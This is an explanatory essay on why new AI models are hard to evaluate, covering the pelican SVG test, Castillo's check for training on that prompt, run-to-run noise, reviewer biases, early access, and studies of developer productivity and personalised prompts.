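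Testing models on more prompts gives a fairer comparison of their drawing ability. In November 2025, Tom Gally, inspired by the pelican test, ran 30 prompts such as "a starfish driving a bulldozer" on nine models. Willison (2026) recommended the collection as a good guide to which models were best at SVG art. Gally's project did not test whether any company had trained its model to do especially well on the pelican.

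### Castillo's experiment

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, tested this directly. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts, each worded almost exactly like Willison's. He ran each prompt three times on each of seven models, three of them Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) and four American (Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra). This produced 1,008 drawings.

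An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each drawing from 1 to 5 for the animal, for the vehicle and for how well the action made sense. Castillo averaged the three ratings into a single score. If a company had trained its model on Willison's prompt, the model should have drawn pelicans, bicycles or the combination better than its other drawings would predict.

The simple rankings showed no sign of this. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, bicycles came second to last among the vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. But a bicycle has more parts to get wrong than a skateboard, and the judge found a missing or disconnected part in two-thirds of the bicycle pictures. A model trained heavily on pelicans and bicycles could still draw them worse than cats on skateboards.

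Castillo therefore fitted a regression, a statistical model that splits each score into parts:

score = company's general level + difficulty of the combination + company's pelican boost + company's bicycle boost + company's extra boost for a pelican on a bicycle + random variation.

He had 21 estimates to examine, three boosts for each of seven companies. The pelican boosts ran from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was close to statistically significant. The bicycle boosts ran from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the exact combination, GLM-5.2 had the largest positive boost, +0.35, with a p-value of 0.12, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme about 12% of the time.

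Only Gemini's bicycle result passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, with a p-value of 0.022. In 21 tests, chance alone should produce about one such result (21 × 0.05 = 1.05). Castillo also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowered the threshold to about 0.002, well below Gemini's p-value, so the result was no longer significant.

He also checked whether the drawings looked memorised, which some people suspected because the pelican always seemed to face right. It did in all 21 of his drawings of a pelican on a bicycle, and no other combination was as consistent. But 60% of all the drawings faced right, as did 81% of those with bicycles and 20 of the 21 with a pelican on a scooter. Recurring details weren't strong evidence of memorisation either, because they also appeared in drawings that nobody has accused AI companies of training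 for, such as the flamingo on a boat, which always came with a sun.

Willison (2026) called Castillo's experiment excellent work and admitted that his own spot checks had never been nearly as diligent. The results make blatant training on the pelican prompt unlikely for these seven models, but they do not rule out smaller effects, because the confidence intervals averaged about ±0.6 points on a five-point scale. The experiment cost roughly $80, which limited it to three drawings per prompt and a single judge. Castillo did not check whether the judge scored the same picture consistently. The judge came from the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, but a general bias toward OpenAI's style would have raised the scores of all Terra's drawings and so would not have affected the comparison between its pelicans and its cats.

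The regression also can't detect whether all seven companies trained on the prompt to the same extent, because it compares each company with the average of the seven. Their shared gain would have made a pelican on a bicycle look like an easy combination, and no company would have stood out. The combination's rank of 42nd counts against this, but nobody knows how low it would have ranked without training.

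Castillo stressed that he could not detect "SVGmaxxing", training to improve SVG drawings in general, which would raise every score in a company's grid. He considered this the more plausible explanation. It could also explain how a small Qwen model beat Opus in April without any cheating on the pelican. However, he did not test that model or Grok 4 Fast, and Topfi's examples remain unexplained.

### Two days of real coding

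Willison has had trouble telling models apart even on serious work. In November 2025 he spent a weekend using a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 on sqlite-utils, his software for working with databases. The model did most of the work on a new version, changing 39 files, adding 2,022 lines and removing 1,173.

When the preview expired at 8pm on Sunday with a few tasks unfinished, Willison switched back to the older and cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, to his surprise, kept working at the same pace. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) concluded that production coding was a less effective way to evaluate a new model than he had expected. He still thought Opus 4.5 was excellent and did not claim that it was no better than Sonnet, only that he had not seen a meaningful difference on his tasks.

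This was not a controlled comparison, since the two models worked on different tasks and Sonnet benefited from what Opus had already built. The tasks may also have been too easy for both models, which is the same problem as saturation in a benchmark.

Willison's later opinion suggests that he missed something important that weekend. In January, Willison (2026) called Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 an inflection point, where small improvements had suddenly made it possible to solve much harder coding problems. By May he dated the change to November and said that coding agents had gone from often working to mostly working. He had spent part of the winter holidays on very ambitious projects, including a version of JavaScript written in Python that he described as buggy, slow and insecure. He later retired quite a few of these projects, but they had tested the models harder than routine work on sqlite-utils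 had.

Willison's remedy is to save the tasks that models fail and try them again on each new model. Any success is then a concrete example of something the older model could not do. He got this tip from Mollick, whose otter on an airplane served a similar purpose for image models. Willison admitted that he had not followed it well enough, because new models had solved his old collection of tasks one by one and he had not replaced them. He wanted AI companies to help by publishing prompts that their previous model had failed and the new one could handle. One such example would excite him far more than a gain of a few percent on a benchmark.

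The shortage of hard tasks was still a problem in June, when Willison spent about five and a half hours with Claude Fable 5 on its release day. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (2026), he wrote that the challenge was finding tasks it couldn't do. He had planned to add one feature, which would let his Datasette Agent software pause and ask the user for approval. Fable added it and made four supporting improvements to another of his projects. Willison thought he had got several days' work out of the model, for tokens that would have cost $110.42 at list prices. He did not give the same job to Opus 4.8, so it is unclear how much of what Fable did was beyond the earlier model.

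Willison did compare the models on a smaller question, asking each to list his open-source projects without searching the web. Because the projects were his, he was unusually well placed to check the answers. Opus 4.8 named a handful, while Fable gave a much longer list with dates. Willison took the longer list as a sign that Fable was a larger model. GPT-5.5 listed even more projects than Fable.

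### Turning prompts into tests

Saved tasks are more useful if someone can rerun them all whenever a new model appears. In July 2026 Willison released a tool for this, built with Jesse Vincent's research lab, Prime Radiant. In *smevals*, Willison (2026) described it as his third attempt at the idea after several years of looking for an approach he liked.

A user starts with a question about models, such as how well they draw in SVG, and writes a set of tasks to answer it, which could include the pelican prompt. The user then chooses one or more configurations, each specifying a model and optionally its instructions, settings or harness. The tool runs every task on every configuration and saves the answers. Grading is a separate step, so a user who thinks of a better check can apply it to the saved answers without paying to generate them again.

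The checks can be very simple. Willison's example tests whether models can write a haiku by checking that the reply has exactly three lines, none of them blank. A program can verify this reliably, but any three lines of text would pass, even if they weren't a haiku. The user can add another model to judge the poem's quality, but would then need to test whether that model gives the same poem the same grade twice, which Castillo did not do.

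## The objections to hands-on impressions, and the evidence on them

One common objection to hands-on judgements is that a first impression may be down to luck. Repeating the test helps with this, and smevals makes that easier. Critics also say that reviewers mistake charm for intelligence, that they can't rank models cleverer than themselves, that their verdicts don't last, and that some reviewers depend on AI companies for early access.

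### A few answers from a random process

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer once and a poor one the next time. Suppose model A gives the better answer 60% of the time and model B the other 40%. Someone who compares them once will pick the wrong model 40% of the time. With 11 independent comparisons, the chance that A wins at least six is

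P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6<sup>k</sup> × 0.4<sup>11−k</sup>, summed from k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75.

One in four reviewers who did this would still recommend the wrong model. Reducing that share to 5% would take about 65 comparisons.

Testers might realistically prefer one model to another 60% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* gave three figures for how often testers preferred that model to GPT-4o, all between 56% and 64%.

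Coding agents' results also vary a lot between runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then scored the results on flights the agents had never seen. When they compared three runs of one agent and model with three runs of another, the weaker combination scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A larger model was clearly better than a smaller one on average, but the smaller one still scored higher 28% of the time when each was run once.

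This finding comes from only one task, but it is a serious problem for anyone who ranks agents after an afternoon's use. It is less serious for someone who wants the work done, because keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, reliably produced a better program.

Large differences between models also take far fewer samples to detect. If the better model wins 90% of comparisons, it will win a majority of three comparisons 97% of the time. For smaller differences, Mowshowitz pools many people's reactions and Mollick repeats his prompts. But pooling cancels only independent errors, and a hundred users who have read the same excited launch post may all make the same mistake.

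Benchmark scores also vary by chance. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs. Chance affects these scores less than it affects the result of a single prompt, because the benchmark averages over 500 tasks, but differences this large could still reverse many of the gaps in launch announcements.

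### Personality and reputation

In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Thane Ruthenis, who thought a company could easily game vibe checks by giving its model a better personality. Ruthenis guessed this explained most of the affection for an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ruthenis had also been taken in by Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports. Its summaries seemed dense and intelligent at first, but most turned out to be "AI slop underneath anyway".

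Ruthenis discovered the mistake by continuing to use the tool. This gives some support to reviews based on months of use, but less to those published on the first day.

A model's reputation can have a similar effect. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models and a web page describing it. The page was accurate for a third of them, named a better model for another third, and named a worse one for the rest. Everyone then used their model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

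People who expected a better model than the one they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, while those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of their finished work depended on which model they actually used, and how it had been described made no significant difference. People's opinions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations, and the changes had almost nothing to do with how good their work was.

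The findings call for caution because the work was graded by GPT-5, which agreed only weakly with human graders, though the human graders also agreed only weakly with one another. Each person also used only one model, in a single session. Morabito and colleagues also apply their conclusion to public leaderboards, but that goes too far for Arena, where voting is blind.

Blind comparisons keep a model's name from influencing users' judgments, and two were run after GPT-5 launched in August 2025. Users had complained so loudly about its cold manner that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within about a day. In one comparison, Surge AI, which sells evaluations and training data to AI companies but paid for this study itself, had 490 people hold 850 conversations with both models on personal subjects such as dating and stress. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9%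 tied. Surge called this a clear preference, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight if people had no preference.

The other comparison ran on a public website built by an anonymous developer. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5. The developer had told both models to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was too easy to tell them apart.

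Neither test asked people to name the model, so both tests measured preference rather than the ability to tell models apart. Still, both results were close to even, while the public reaction had been furious. Some of the anger may have come from expectations or from losing a familiar product without warning. Some may also have come from differences that build up over months of conversation, which a few blind prompts would miss.

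Blind comparisons don't remove the influence of personality, because readers can be charmed by an answer without knowing which model wrote it. Someone who wants to vent about a bad day can reasonably prefer the warmer model, but that preference is poor evidence about which model is better at accounting.

The reasons people give for a preference may be even less reliable than the preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain why. On some trials, the answer they had rejected was secretly shown as their choice when they were asked to explain it. They missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. The texts were unfamiliar and participants had little reason to care about them, so a programmer describing a week's work with a model should do better. Still, the result is a reason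 to ask for examples as well as explanations in a reaction thread.

### Models that are better than the judge

In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke compares judging AI to judging chess programs without ratings. He is not a strong player and would lose to programs from the early 1980s. Progress would seem to him to have stopped around then, though modern programs have twice the rating. In the same way, people may notice a model improving until it passes them and then see no further change.

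The analogy leaves out that a weak player can watch two chess programs play each other and see which one wins. Much of the work people give to AI can also be judged by its result. A user can run a program without understanding how the model wrote it, and proof-checking software can verify a proof that few mathematicians could follow. Essays, business strategies and legal advice are harder to judge, because their results may take years to arrive or never become clear.

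Experts can still see faults that models miss, as Mollick did with his recreated Auden course. Goedecke himself often gives a model a problem he is already working on, because he understands it well enough to judge the answer. This is slow, and if the model is bad, he may have wasted the effort.

In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy asked his followers to compare answers from GPT-4 and the new GPT-4.5 to five questions. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* gives GPT-4.5's share of the vote as 56%, 43% and 35% on the first three. GPT-4.5 won only one of the five, according to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 Reviewed* (2025), but Karpathy preferred its answers on all of them and attributed the difference to "high taste". He may have been right, but anyone whose preferred model lost a vote could give the same explanation.

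### Verdicts that did not last

GPT-5 got a very negative reception, yet three months later Goedecke preferred a version of it to every other model for coding agents. He found it slower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but thought it solved more hard problems.

Part of the trouble was that early users had not all tried the same model. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models, with software that chose one for each request. The day after launch, Sam Altman said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that this software had been broken for much of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Even when it worked, Mollick complained in a comment quoted by Willison (2025), people sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz reported that many users saw nearly all the value in the Thinking and Pro versions.

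The benchmarks were a better early guide in this case. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on a test of real coding problems, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4o.

Gemini 3 Pro, one of Lambert's examples of misleading scores, instead drew praise at first and criticism later. At its launch, the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose wondered whether Google was "taking their crown back", but by February Lambert was writing in Interconnects that people had hailed a "false king". His complaint was specifically about coding agents, so Gemini may have deserved some of the praise for other work.

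Defenders of hands-on use can fairly reply that the later verdicts also came from hands-on use. Further use corrected the early verdicts, but too late for anyone who had chosen a model in the first week.

A verdict on a model can also change because the judges have changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million blind Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024, all on models whose versions stayed fixed. For 14 pairs of models that were often compared in both years, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

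Chen and colleagues allowed for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, but their data did not include the prompts themselves, so people may have been asking harder questions in ways the researchers could not detect. If the finding is right, a review that says one model is better than another should stay accurate for longer than one that calls a model excellent. Rising standards might also explain some complaints that a model has got worse, but they cannot explain why GPT-5's reputation improved.

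### Early access

An AI company decides who gets to try a model before its release. A reviewer who is too harsh might not be invited next time, and would then publish late and lose readers. Even if every reviewer is honest, early reviews can skew positive because the company can invite people who tend to like its products. Marcus made a similar complaint about GPT-6 Astra.

Willison had early access to GPT-5, and VentureBeat quoted him as saying he had not spotted a single hallucination, or invented fact, in his own use. Most of the public responded much less warmly to the model. The early access may have influenced him, or he may have used the model for work it was good at.

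His record with Claude Opus 4.5 is evidence to the contrary. He told readers that he had used a preview and that he had worked just as fast after going back to the older model, which was probably not the result Anthropic wanted. Such disclosure lets readers discount a review, but it doesn't show what a skeptic who wasn't invited to the preview would have found. Mowshowitz's reaction threads help here, since most of the people who answer them are ordinary users who have no early access to lose.

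### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The best-known evidence against trusting impressions is a trial that METR ran in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most of those who used it chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

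The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without it) − 1,

after adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact S was +19%, so the tasks had taken longer, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%.

The developers also reported the times themselves, but they recorded each task's time separately. Their overall impression was wrong, which was an easy mistake to make because no developer did the same task both with and without AI.

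The slowdown finding is now dated because the tools tested are almost two years old, and Becker and colleagues warned even then that later models might speed up the same developers. METR (2025) considered it a more reliable lesson that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. It called the data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. The true speedup was therefore probably larger than measured.

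METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers and published the results in May. The median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

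All of this evidence is about perceived productivity, not developers' ability to rank models. Someone who is wrong about how much time AI saves may still be right that Claude is more helpful than Gemini. The Arena votes suggest that comparisons between models are more reliable than estimates of time saved.

A natural experiment came closer to comparing models. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users fell back on Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of these developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The share of their proposed changes that were accepted into a project within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

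This result fits poorly with both the benchmark and users' enthusiasm for Fable, but the measure is weak. More than 90% of these developers' changes were already being merged. In a sample that Hua checked, developers had merged 95% of their changes themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A better model could have produced better code or taken on harder problems without changing the merge rate.

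### Users who want different things

Two people who disagree about a model may both be right if they want different things from it. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Feelings to Metrics*, first asking 51 volunteers from social media how they judge models. Of the volunteers, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across one that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. In judging answers, 92% looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for how well the answer fitted their way of working. Almost all the volunteers were technical people, so these figures may not hold for the general public.

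The researchers then collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They concluded that vibe-testers personalize both what they ask and how they judge the answer. One reviewer might paste in a large program and want a fix with no commentary, while another might ask for a simple explanation and care about the tone.

To test whether these choices matter, they invented four users, from a beginner who wanted clear explanations to an advanced developer who wanted efficient code and little guidance. A language model rewrote standard coding problems as each user might have asked them. As a control, other versions changed the wording without adding anything about the user. If only one of two models solved a problem, that model won. Otherwise, LLM judges chose between the answers according to the user's priorities.

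These were the win rates of GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, on one of the two sets of problems:

| Invented user | Original prompt | Personalised prompt | Neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.93 |

The first column is the simplest evidence that users' needs matter. Every user started with the same prompts, yet GPT-5.1 almost always lost for the beginner and almost always won for the advanced developer. It tended to give short solutions, while the smaller model wrote like a tutor. When the prompts made it clear that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 explained more and usually won. Neutral rewording had almost no effect, so rephrasing alone did not cause the change.

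A beginner and an expert could therefore post opposite verdicts on the same model even if both were careful, and averaging their votes would hide what each needed to know. The effect depends on the models, though. In a comparison of two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, the beginner's preference did not change at all.

Itzhak and colleagues are cautious about trusting the LLM judges. No actual beginner took part, and both of the competing models were on the judging panel. Six graduate students checked only 32 comparisons, none of them between these two models. On the original prompts, the students agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time. Agreement was lower on the personalised prompts, which made up only eight of the comparisons and had longer answers that were harder to assess. The researchers call that part of the check inconclusive, so the jump from 0.03 to 0.77 may partly reflect the judges'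 own preferences.
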